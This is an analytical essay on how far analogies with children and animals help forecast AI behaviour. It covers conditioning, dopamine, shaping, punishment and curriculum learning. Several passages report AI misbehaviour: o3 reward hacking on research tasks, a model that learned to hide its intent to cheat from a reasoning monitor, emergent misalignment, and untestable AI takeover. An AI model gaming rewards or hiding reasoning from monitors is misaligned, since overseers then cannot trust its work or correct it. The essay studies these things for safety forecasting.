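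Some evidence suggests that careful use of analogies improves forecasts. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured method, experts supplied analogies and information about them, and an administrator turned this into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

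That is a substantial improvement, though it comes from only eight situations. Experts with direct experience of a similar conflict probably also knew more to begin with, which may partly explain the 60%. And human conflicts resemble one another far more than a childhood resembles gradient descent. The result is evidence against ignoring analogies altogether, but it doesn't show how accurate developmental comparisons are. Barnett's complaint about people who offer a comparison and stop there still applies, because in Green and Armstrong's method the experts did not make the final forecast.

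### When researchers can test the model instead

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that controlled experiments on people are slow and expensive, and that ethics and law limit them. Researchers can give one AI system an enormous range of prompts, change its training and test it again, often at little cost. (He sets aside the possibility that AI systems deserve moral concern, which could limit these experiments too.)

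For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside those fields, eight times each. The medicine model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sport model 27.3%. A story about a child in bad company might have suggested looking for this effect, but nobody could have worked out these rates from it. After such an experiment, a forecaster should start from the measured rates and would gain very little from the story.

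Analogies are then most useful for deciding which experiments to run. Cheap tests also remove the excuse for leaving the intermediate step unchecked.

Experiments on model organisms also need extrapolation, since their purpose is to study problems that could emerge in more advanced systems (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show how easily this can go wrong. They compared two models that displayed the same planted habit about 71% of the time. One could still hold an ordinary conversation, but the other had deteriorated and repeated itself. A researcher who measured only the planted habit would have thought the two equally good.

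The damage can change what an experiment seems to show. Wang and his co-authors examined 19 such models with a *logit lens*, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activity into words. The tool revealed the planted habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Badly damaged models could therefore make a useful tool look poor. Earlier work on narrow fine-tuning found the opposite problem, because the training left traces that made hidden behaviour too easy to detect. The correlation comes from only three planted habits, so it may not hold widely, but it is a good enough reason to ask the six questions about model organisms as well as children.

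Wang and colleagues also found that none of 11 earlier projects had fully reported how well their models could still chat.

### Outcomes that nobody can test yet

Some outcomes can't be tested safely, even when experiments are easy to run. Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers may want to know whether an AI would take control if it really could, but they can't safely give it that opportunity, so they have to infer the answer from situations where it doesn't have one. As systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test, because a system that can manipulate people or break into computers has dangerous options in more of them.

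Other tests are impractical for a duller reason, which is that tasks lasting many months yield few examples.

People sometimes make confident predictions without a direct test. Carlsmith is sure that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. He can base that confidence on Bob's past behaviour and on long experience of how friends behave. Extending it to an AI that has behaved well in conversation would assume that the AI's good behaviour comes from the same kind of motive as Bob's.

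People disagree about how much safe experiments can tell us about such cases. In his 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky stresses that a fatal failure with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, allows no second attempt. Some commenters took earlier versions of the argument to deny that we can learn anything from experiments. Others answered that the question was whether we can learn *enough*. One commenter thought the remaining disagreement was about how much of what we learn from safe cases applies to dangerous ones, and that the post's arguments couldn't settle this.

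One historical comparison in that debate is France's Maginot Line. The Germans got past it, and France fell before it could try another defence. A commenter observed that the German attack also had only one chance and succeeded, so having a single attempt isn't by itself a reason to expect failure. The comparison illustrates the consequences of failure, but we would need reasons to think AI developers are more like the defenders than the attackers before using it as a forecast.

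Physicists face a similar problem with black holes, which are predicted to emit faint radiation that is hard to observe. Laboratories can build "dumb holes", systems whose equations match those for black holes, and look for the equivalent radiation there. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) discusses the objection that analogies only repeat background knowledge. Observations of dumb holes avoid this objection because they would be new evidence. Critics reply that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes, so even a perfect match between equations may not be enough.

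The best analogue for an AI system is usually another AI system, but comparisons with people or animals can help researchers decide what to vary when they test one. For example, if adolescents who behave well under supervision behave worse when it becomes unpredictable, researchers could vary how often a model has reason to expect inspection. They would keep every option available to the model harmless and repeat the test on successively more capable models. If the difference between inspected and uninspected behaviour grew with capability, they would have a specific reason to distrust good behaviour in the next model. A shrinking difference might mean that the models had become more trustworthy, or only that they had become better at recognising the test.

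## Learning from reward and punishment in animals and machines

Of the developmental comparisons, the one between training an animal and training a model on reward has the strongest case for a shared mechanism. In both, the learner changes when an outcome differs from what it predicted. Engineers took this idea from psychologists, and neuroscientists later found signs of it in the brain.

### Learning from surprise

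In a conditioning experiment, a psychologist pairs a neutral signal, such as a light, with something the animal wants, such as food, until the animal responds to the light as though expecting food. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s showed that presenting the signal and the food close together isn't enough to produce this learning, although early researchers had assumed it was. If a rat has already learned that a light means food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light before the food arrives, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already made the food predictable. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

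In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains it:

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\,\Bigl(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Bigr).$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly signal $i$ predicts the outcome, $\lambda$ is the strength the outcome can support, and the sum is over all signals present. The rates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ depend on how noticeable the signal and the outcome are. If $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha_i\beta=0.5$, the light's strength goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and eventually about 1 over successive trials. When the sound is then added, the error is $1-(1+0)=0$, so the sound's strength stays at zero. Doubling the food to $\lambda=2$ would raise the error to 1, and the sound would gain 0.5 on the next trial. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that changing the amount of a reward does restore learning in this way.

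The rule works from one trial to the next and has no way to represent time within a trial. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limit with *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of all the reward still to come from a situation $s$. When it moves to the next situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the error is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(s)$, so it can correct an estimate at once instead of waiting to see how everything turns out.

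Suppose a light comes on, there is a pause, and then a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let $\gamma=0.9$, let all estimates start at zero, and let the learner add half of each error to its estimate. On the first trial, the only error comes at the juice, where $\delta=1+0-0=1$, and it raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to pause has an error of $0+0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$, which raises the value of the light to about 0.23, and the error at the juice falls to 0.5. After many trials, the pause is worth 1, the light is worth 0.9, and neither step has an error. The light still comes without warning, so its arrival gives an error of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$.

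| Situation | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 1 |
| After learning | 0.81 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0.81 | −1 |

### Dopamine as a prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this error with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that other parts of the brain use in learning and motivation. The monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice didn't come, their activity fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. These three results are the rows of the table. Between 55% and 80%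 of the neurons responded in this way.

The match was only a correlation, but the theory also made testable predictions. If prediction errors drive learning, artificially creating one should prevent blocking. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats by using light to activate dopamine neurons when a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats learned about the signal that would otherwise have been blocked.

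Later work has complicated this account, which is still disputed. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that don't behave like prediction errors, dopamine levels that climb as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and dopamine-dependent learning that involves no reward. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original account "probably too simple", though they still defend a version of it. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) presents new experiments as a vindication of temporal-difference errors, while *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the animals in one of those experiments may have treated different signals as equivalent, which would also explain the result.

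One recent challenge matters for comparisons with AI. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this when trials were a minute apart but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups took about the same total time. The number of trials needed differed by a similar ratio between intervals of 30 and 300 seconds. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reward makes the animal look back for what came before it.

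Nothing like this happens when a language model is trained. The size of each change to the model depends on the example and on settings the developer chooses, not on whether the computer waits a minute or a month between examples. Even if spacing out rewards works well for dogs, that gives us no reason to expect the same benefit in a model.

The use of an expectation does carry over. The simplest reward training for language models also depends on $R-b$, an answer's score minus the model's average on that problem. If the model averages 0.9, a correct answer worth 1 gives a difference of only 0.1, but if it averages 0.1, the difference is 0.9 and the answer has a larger effect. This is the same kind of error as in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, though here it changes the probability of an answer and not only a prediction.

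The comparison is also unusual because the AI's learning rule is written in the developer's program, while neuroscientists still disagree about the monkey's. We can work out most of what this rule implies about AI without evidence from monkeys.

### Shaping and the circling bicycle

An animal can't earn a reward for something it never does, so trainers reward small steps towards the behaviour they want. Psychologists call this *shaping*. According to Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, B. F. Skinner used it to teach pigeons to turn in circles, walk in figures of eight and play a kind of ping-pong. *Reinforcement* also gives the example of a child who is rewarded first for picking up one toy, then for picking up five, and finally for cleaning the whole room.

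Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal, which it would hardly ever reach by chance. In their first attempts, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each approach. Riding in circles of the right size also keeps a bicycle very stable. Brown University (2024) tells the story in teaching slides but attributes the circling to a reward for balancing, which makes a risky turn towards the goal unattractive. Either reward could produce the same circles, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which one caused them.

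Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Assign every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might measure how close it is to the goal. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, give the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a journey of $T$ moves, the intermediate potentials cancel:

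$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the final state, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the learner does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to keep a worse policy from scoring best.

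The bicycle shows how this works. Suppose it starts at point $A$, can move to a nearer point $B$, and from there can either go on to the goal, which is worth 10, or return to $A$. Let $\gamma=0.99$. With no extra reward, the direct ride is worth $0.99\times10=9.9$ and circling between $A$ and $B$ is worth nothing. Now add 1 for every move that brings the bicycle closer. The direct ride is worth $1+0.99\times11\approx11.9$, but circling for ever is worth

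$$1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99^2}\approx50.3.$$

With potentials of 0 at $A$, 1 at $B$ and 0 at the goal, the move from $A$ to $B$ gives a reward of 0.99 and the move back gives −1. After discounting, the lap's total reward is $0.99-0.99\times1=0$. The last move, from $B$ to the goal, also gives −1, which after discounting cancels the reward the bicycle received for reaching $B$.

| Extra reward | Direct ride | Circling for ever |
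|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 0 |
| 1 for each move closer | 11.9 | 50.3 |
| Based on potential | 9.9 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees that the extra reward won't change the original goal, but the extra reward also can't improve a badly chosen goal. If developers reward a language model for passing tests when they want a working program, the behaviour that passes the most tests will still earn the most reward after they add a potential-based bonus.

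### People use rewards as messages

People routinely make the bicycle designers' mistake when they teach. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes an owner who wants her dog to walk along a path into the house and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that only wanted biscuits would walk back and forth on the path and never go in. In the paper's experiments, people teaching virtual dogs to follow a path strongly tended to give rewards that could be exploited in this way, even across several stages of training and with learners that responded to the rewards as reinforcement.

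Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean their rewards as messages. When parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, they expect him to think that using the toilet is right, not just that it gets him sweets. Formally, a learner that interprets rewards this way uses Bayes' rule to infer which target behaviour best explains the teacher's feedback. It has no reason to circle back for the same reward, because it has already learned from the first one that the step was correct.

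A child may work out what a parent meant even when the parent's praise or other rewards are badly chosen. Reward training adjusts a model to increase its score, and the model doesn't get to consider what the developer meant. Good results in families therefore don't show that equally careless rewards would work for a model. But the experiments studied teachers, and they don't show how often real children infer the purpose behind rewards.

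### Animals and models that exploit a reward

Some animals learn to get rewards in ways that don't serve the rewards' purpose. At a marine research centre in Mississippi, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. In 2003 Anuschka de Rohan reported in the *Guardian* that a dolphin called Kelly kept paper under a rock and tore off a small piece whenever a trainer came by, so that one sheet earned several fish. Rats can go further when an experimenter gives them a bar that sends current to an electrode near their dopamine pathways. Schultz and colleagues note that rats often choose pressing the bar over food and sex.

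AI researchers call the equivalent in machines *reward hacking*. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write programs and rewarded it when they passed tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as ending the run before all the tests were done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time.

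The dolphin makes the result with o3 easy to picture, but it is less clear that cases like hers made it more predictable. If some behaviour scores higher than the intended one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, then a learner that stumbles on that behaviour will tend to keep it. So even without evidence from animals, we should expect reward hacking to be common wherever the scoring has a flaw that the learner can find.

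We can't tell from optimization alone whether real, imperfect learners will find the flaws in a reward. Animals show that some do, which was useful to know before there were examples in machines. After 1998 the bicycle was a better example because it came from the same family of methods as current AI training. The dolphin and the rats gave no basis for predicting that METR would find reward hacking rates of 30% on one set of tasks and 1% on another. That difference is easier to explain by what information the model had.

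Evidence from animals could even lead a forecaster to underestimate how far an AI system will exploit its reward. An animal values food less as it fills up, and Kelly would eventually have had enough fish. A score has no such limit unless a developer builds one in, so the bicycle would have kept circling. The rats with electrodes are a closer parallel to AI training because the current bypasses much of what normally makes an animal stop.

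o3's answers to METR suggest another difference, which is that a language model can often explain what its trainers want, as Kelly presumably could not with the litter scheme. A developer who sees a model cheat therefore can't assume that it misunderstood the task, and clearer instructions may not be enough to stop the cheating.

### Punishment and honesty

The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes a study by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee of three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in West Africa. The children lived in the same neighbourhood, but teachers at one school routinely beat, slapped or pinched pupils for offences as small as forgetting a pencil, while teachers at the other used scolding and time-outs. An experimenter played a guessing game with each child, then told the child not to peek at a toy and left the room.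 Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked about it, just over half of the peekers from the less punitive school lied, while nearly all of those from the punitive school lied, and did so more convincingly.

Baker and colleagues saw something similar in their model. It reasoned in words before it acted, and its reasoning often revealed an intention to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the reasoning. They then penalized reasoning that showed this intention. A little training with the penalty reduced the cheating somewhat, but after enough training the model still cheated at a high rate and its reasoning no longer revealed it. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means tolerating some visible misconduct.

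Simple arithmetic predicts this. Suppose cheating earns a score of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, the penalty for a visible intention to cheat is 0.8, and hiding that intention lowers the score by 0.1 because it makes the reasoning less useful. Open cheating then scores 0.2, honesty 0.4 and hidden cheating 0.9. Raising the penalty lowers only the score for open cheating. For honesty to score highest, the developers would have to fix the tests or catch the cheating itself.

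A version of the same calculation fits the children. Say that confessing brings punishment $P$, and a liar has a probability $q$ of being found out and then gets the same punishment. Lying saves $(1-q)P$ on average. If telling a lie also has some fixed cost $c$, in effort or guilt, it pays when

$$(1-q)P>c,$$

so a harsher school makes it pay for more children. The children and the model then share a mechanism, though a very general one, and somebody who understood the incentives would have expected concealment in the model without knowing about the schools.

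The evidence from children is also less secure than the experiment with the model. Baker and colleagues could add the penalty while leaving the rest of the training unchanged, but Talwar and Lee could not assign children to schools, and parents who choose a school that beats children may differ from other parents in ways that affect lying. Later studies found similar correlations but did not establish the cause. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) reports that among 196 children aged 9 to 11, those with rejecting parents were more likely to lie. Psychologists at the National University of Singapore followed 302 families and found that harsh punishment at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight. But deceptive behaviour at eight also predicted harsher punishment at nine, so part of the correlation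 may arise because parents punish deceptive children more harshly.

The NUS researchers propose a less general mechanism, in which harsh punishment leads children to believe that they mustn't make mistakes or that they have to do well to be liked, and they lie to meet these expectations. If that is the main cause, the children's resemblance to the model is mostly superficial, because the penalty in Baker's experiment could work without any such belief.

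The children do suggest one prediction that the arithmetic doesn't. The experimenter came from outside the school and had not threatened to beat anyone, yet the children from the punitive school lied to her more. They may simply have expected the usual punishment. If instead they had acquired a general habit of concealment, a model penalised for revealing bad intentions in programming tasks might also become less candid in tasks where nothing penalises candour. That is a specific claim, and researchers could test it by comparing models trained with and without the penalty. (Whether learning to cheat also spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour is a separate matter, which depends heavily on what models learn from human text.)

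### Instincts that overrule reward

Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who ran a business training animals for shows and advertisements, found that reward sometimes fails even when the trainer has set it up correctly. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, most of them successfully. One exception was a raccoon that had to drop coins into a metal box for food. It was slow to let go of a single coin, and when given two it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior got worse with time, although the rubbing earned nothing.

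The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. The pigs did well at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually one took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier only strengthened the habit. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. Pigs root for their food and raccoons rub and rinse theirs, and the animals began to treat an object that stood for food in the same way.

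These animals did the opposite of reward hacking. A reward hacker collects more reward than its trainer intended, whereas the pigs collected less than they could have. Anyone who cites "animal training" as a precedent for AI therefore has to say which of these two nearly opposite results they mean.

Pigeons make the conflict even clearer. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, they start to peck it, though the food would come anyway. They go on pecking, if less often, when the experimenter withholds food every time they do. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, showed how this could happen in a temporal-difference learner with an added instinct. Let $v$ be the food the bird expects per trial, and let $q_N$ and $q_G$ be the learned values of not pecking and pecking. The probability of not pecking is

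$$p=\sigma\bigl(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N-q_G)-\omega v]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, $\mu$ sets how sharply the bird favours the better option, and $\omega$ is the weight of instinct. Once the bird has learned that only restraint brings food, $q_N=1$ and $q_G=0$. With $\mu=5$ and $\omega=0.2$, it holds back on about 95% of trials. With $\omega=0.8$ it does so on only about 38%, and loses the food on the rest.

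The last term grows with $v$, so the bird's urge to peck gets stronger as it learns to expect more food. This may be why the pigs misbehaved only after they had mastered the task, though Dayan and colleagues modelled pigeons and a maze rather than pigs.

A language model starts reward training with strong habits from pretraining, which could act like instincts. Developers often strengthen these habits on purpose by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of this penalty, $p_0$ is an answer's probability before reward training and $R$ is the answer's score, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_0\,e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose an old habit has $p_0=0.99$ and a score of 0, while the desired answer has $p_0=0.01$ and a score of 1. The desired answer ends up with a probability of about 60%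 when $\beta=0.2$ and over 99% when $\beta=0.1$.

A model's old habits can thus persist despite reward too, but the mechanism differs from the one in the Brelands' animals. In this formula, the old habit doesn't get stronger as expected reward rises. Reward training also changes the same weights that hold the habit, whereas a pig's instinct to root survives its training. Pretrained habits should therefore slow reward training, but the pigs give little reason to expect those habits to return while training continues.

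The psychologist John Garcia found a different limit. In 1966 he and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweet water from a spout that set off light and noise. They then gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill with X-rays. As Garcia (1981) recalls, the shocked rats later avoided water that came with light and noise but not sweet water, while the sick rats did the opposite. He repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and got the same pattern. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 study lacked important controls, which later experiments supplied.

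Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't produce this pattern if each signal and each outcome has its own fixed learning rate. The rats learned to associate illness with taste more than with light, which requires $\alpha_{\text{taste}}>\alpha_{\text{light}}$, but they associated shock with light more than with taste, which requires $\alpha_{\text{light}}>\alpha_{\text{taste}}$. These can't both be true, so the rate must depend on the particular pair of signal and outcome. This makes sense for a rat, since food is much more likely than a light to have made it ill.

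A pretrained model surely also learns some pairings more easily than others, but because of the text it was trained on, not a history of poisoning. Garcia's work is a reason for AI researchers to look for such differences before assuming that a reward will teach one lesson as readily as another, but it can't be used to predict which differences they will find.

### Applying the six questions

These comparisons do very differently on the six questions.

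| Question | Exploiting a reward | Hiding misconduct under punishment | Drifting back to old habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and causal in the source? | Yes for rats with electrodes; the dolphin is an anecdote | Only partly, since nobody assigned children to schools | Fairly, across several species |
| Cause known? | Yes, the reward differs from its purpose | Incentives, beliefs about mistakes, or both | Probably an inherited response to signs of food |
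| Counterpart checked in AI? | Yes | Yes for incentives, no for beliefs | No |
| Critical difference? | Animals have enough; scores have no such limit | A model may lack the child's beliefs | Reward training can overwrite a model's habits |
| Specific, made in advance and unlikely otherwise? | No, optimization already predicts it | Only the claim that concealment spreads | Specific, but nobody has tested it |
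| Unlike sources agree? | Yes, including a simulated bicycle | Children and one kind of model | Only animals |

The animal comparison for reward exploitation does well on most of the questions but adds very little to a forecast. Suppose the logic of optimization alone leads us to put the probability that a capable model will exploit a visible flaw in its scoring at 0.9. If the animal cases apply fully and imply 0.95, they raise the forecast by only 0.05. The idea that concealment spreads is much less secure. Suppose we start from a base rate of 0.3, give the mechanism a 0.3 probability of operating, and put the probability of the outcome at 0.7 if it does. The comparison then raises the forecast by $0.3\times(0.7-0.3)=0.12$. These figures are guesses, but they show why the weaker comparison may be more useful to follow up, since it concerns something we can't already infer from the reward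 rule.

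## Teaching order and sensitive periods

In shaping, animal trainers reward easy steps before hard ones, and schools teach addition before algebra. Both assume that what a learner meets first affects what it can learn later. According to *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), the first experiment on teaching order dates from 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart with or without a planned sequence of examples.

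AI researchers have borrowed two claims about timing from the study of children and animals. One is that learners do better if they start with easy material. The other is that some experiences have to come early, during a *sensitive period*, to have their full effect. Researchers usually call this period a *critical period* if later experience can't make up for what the learner missed. Experimenters can test both claims on neural networks by giving the same data to identical networks in different orders.

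### Elman's network

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with 10 nouns, 12 verbs and the word "who". The network was *recurrent*, meaning that at each word it also received its previous internal state, which served as its memory. In a sentence like "boys who chase dogs see girls", it had to retain the plural "boys" through the relative clause to predict a plural verb such as "see" rather than "sees".

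When Elman gave the network the full language from the start, it failed to master even the sentences it trained on. He then divided the training into five stages. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, the second had 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and so on until all 10,000 were complex. The network went through each set five times and learned the language well. Its predictions scored 0.852 for agreement with the actual word frequencies, where 1 is perfect.

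Elman pointed out that this isn't how children learn, because they hear all kinds of adult sentences from the beginning, while their memory and attention span grow. He therefore ran a second simulation with the full language throughout, but at first he wiped the network's memory after every third or fourth word. He lengthened the interval in stages and finally stopped wiping the memory. The first stage now took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up performing as well as in the first simulation.

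In Elman's explanation, the short memory limits the network to learning from short sentences and fragments. It picks up basic distinctions from these, such as noun and verb, which narrow the search when it starts learning from longer sentences. The psychologist Elissa Newport had already proposed that children learn languages well partly because they can take in so little at once, an idea she called "less is more".

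Starting small can also do harm, as Elman showed with a network that had to answer yes when exactly one of two switches was on. If the trainer holds back the case where both are on, the network usually learns to answer yes when *at least* one is on, because that rule fits all the examples so far. It then typically can't unlearn the rule when the trainer adds the missing case. So whether easy material helps depends on which wrong rules also fit it, and a developer can't learn that from a comparison with childhood.

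### Rohde and Plaut's contrary result

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce Elman's finding and got the opposite result. They used six versions of a language similar to Elman's. For each version, they trained 20 networks on the full language from the start and 20 on simple sentences first. The networks that started with the full language did better overall, and starting with simple sentences didn't give better results in any version.

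They then copied Elman's training settings as closely as they could. Starting with the full language still gave a lower error than starting small, 0.088 against 0.107. But their own settings had given an error of 0.0042 on the same kind of language, about twenty times lower. This suggests that Elman's first network failed because its settings were poor rather than because the full language was too hard for it. It doesn't explain why starting small helped his network but not theirs.

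Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, did find one case where starting small helped. It was an artificial language in which every sentence was complex and the relative clause contained no information about the main clause, so the network had to retain a fact across a stretch of irrelevant words. Ordinary language is rarely like that. In "the dog who barked", "barked" fits "dog", and such links help a network keep track of the noun. They reported that simplified input and limited memory did more harm as the artificial languages became more like English in this respect.

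Rohde and Plaut (1999) thought recurrent networks don't need a teacher to put short patterns first, because the networks learn short patterns first anyway and build up to longer ones. A network trained only on simple sentences at first can settle on a way of representing them that it later has to rebuild.

### Curriculum learning

The idea returned in a more general form in 2009. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined a curriculum as a series of training sets that begins with easy examples and ends with the full data. If $P(z)$ is how often example $z$ occurs in the full data, then at stage $\lambda$ the trainer draws it with probability

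$$Q_\lambda(z)\propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

The weight $W_\lambda(z)$ can only rise as training proceeds, and it reaches 1 for every example at the end. The variety of the examples also has to increase. Suppose half the data is easy, with a weight of 1, and half is hard. When the hard examples have a weight of 0, the network trains only on easy ones. Hard examples make up a third of its training data when their weight is 0.5, and half when their weight reaches 1.

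Bengio and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some networks followed a curriculum, training first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less. The best results came from spending the first 128 of the 256 training rounds on these easier shapes. The curriculum networks had seen a wider range of pictures, so the team also trained networks on both sets mixed together, and these still did significantly worse. The comparison is more convincing because the team had chosen the training settings that worked best without a curriculum.

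The curriculum had a much smaller effect in their language experiment. The network read five-word windows of text from Wikipedia and ranked 20,000 words by how well each would fit at the end. With a curriculum, it began with windows containing only the 5,000 most common words, and each pass added 5,000 more. This lowered the average logarithm of the correct word's rank from 2.83 to 2.78. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 17 to about 16.

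*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested the idea far more thoroughly, by training over 25,000 networks to recognise images. The study tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with images added in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. With ordinary training time and clean data, no order reliably beat shuffling all the images from the start.

Many of the curricula beat the average run of ordinary training. But someone who tries hundreds of curricula and reports the best will usually find one that looks good by luck. Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training the same advantage by running it 540 times, averaging the runs in groups of three, and keeping the best group. The benefit of curricula then disappeared. Choosing the best-fitting of many analogies after seeing a result has the same problem.

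Curricula did help in two situations. When Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, easy-to-hard order improved accuracy and hard-to-easy order didn't. Easy-to-hard order also helped by a large margin when they deliberately mislabelled 20% to 80% of the images. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% kept the mislabelled images out of training altogether. The benefit there came from avoiding bad data, so it is little evidence that simple lessons lay a foundation for harder ones.

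Wu and colleagues cautioned against applying their results to very different tasks. They also noted that large language models are closer to the two situations where order helped, because they usually see most of their data only once and learn from messy text.

### Training on a child's quantity of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. According to *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), people need at most about 100 million words to reach a native level, while developers of large models use trillions. The challenge's two standard tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge's aims as making training more efficient and finding out which features of human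 learning, from innate biases to conversation, let children learn from so few words.

The comparison with children is loose. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that models may go through the text ten times, with no limit on computing power, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. The model also learns from text rather than from someone talking about things they can both see.

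Many entrants in the first edition tried curricula inspired by child development. The organisers, Warstadt and colleagues, reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest gains. The winning entries instead used an improved network design. In the second edition, the best system was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.

The model that ranked first on language tasks in the smaller track in 2025 also learned by filling in hidden words, but as training went on, it changed which words were hidden based on how well it could already predict them. This is a kind of curriculum, but it is based on the model's own performance rather than on an idea of what a child would find easy.

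*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* supports the same distinction. It ordered examples by an estimate of how much training on each one affects the model's predictions. Models trained in this order scored over 10 percentage points higher on benchmarks than models trained in random order. Developmental psychology had suggested that order might matter, but the useful measure of difficulty was calculated from the model itself.

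For the fourth edition of BabyLM, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues added a track with English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), entrants must also save copies of their models at several points in training, so researchers can compare the course of learning as well as its result.

### Ordering text for larger models

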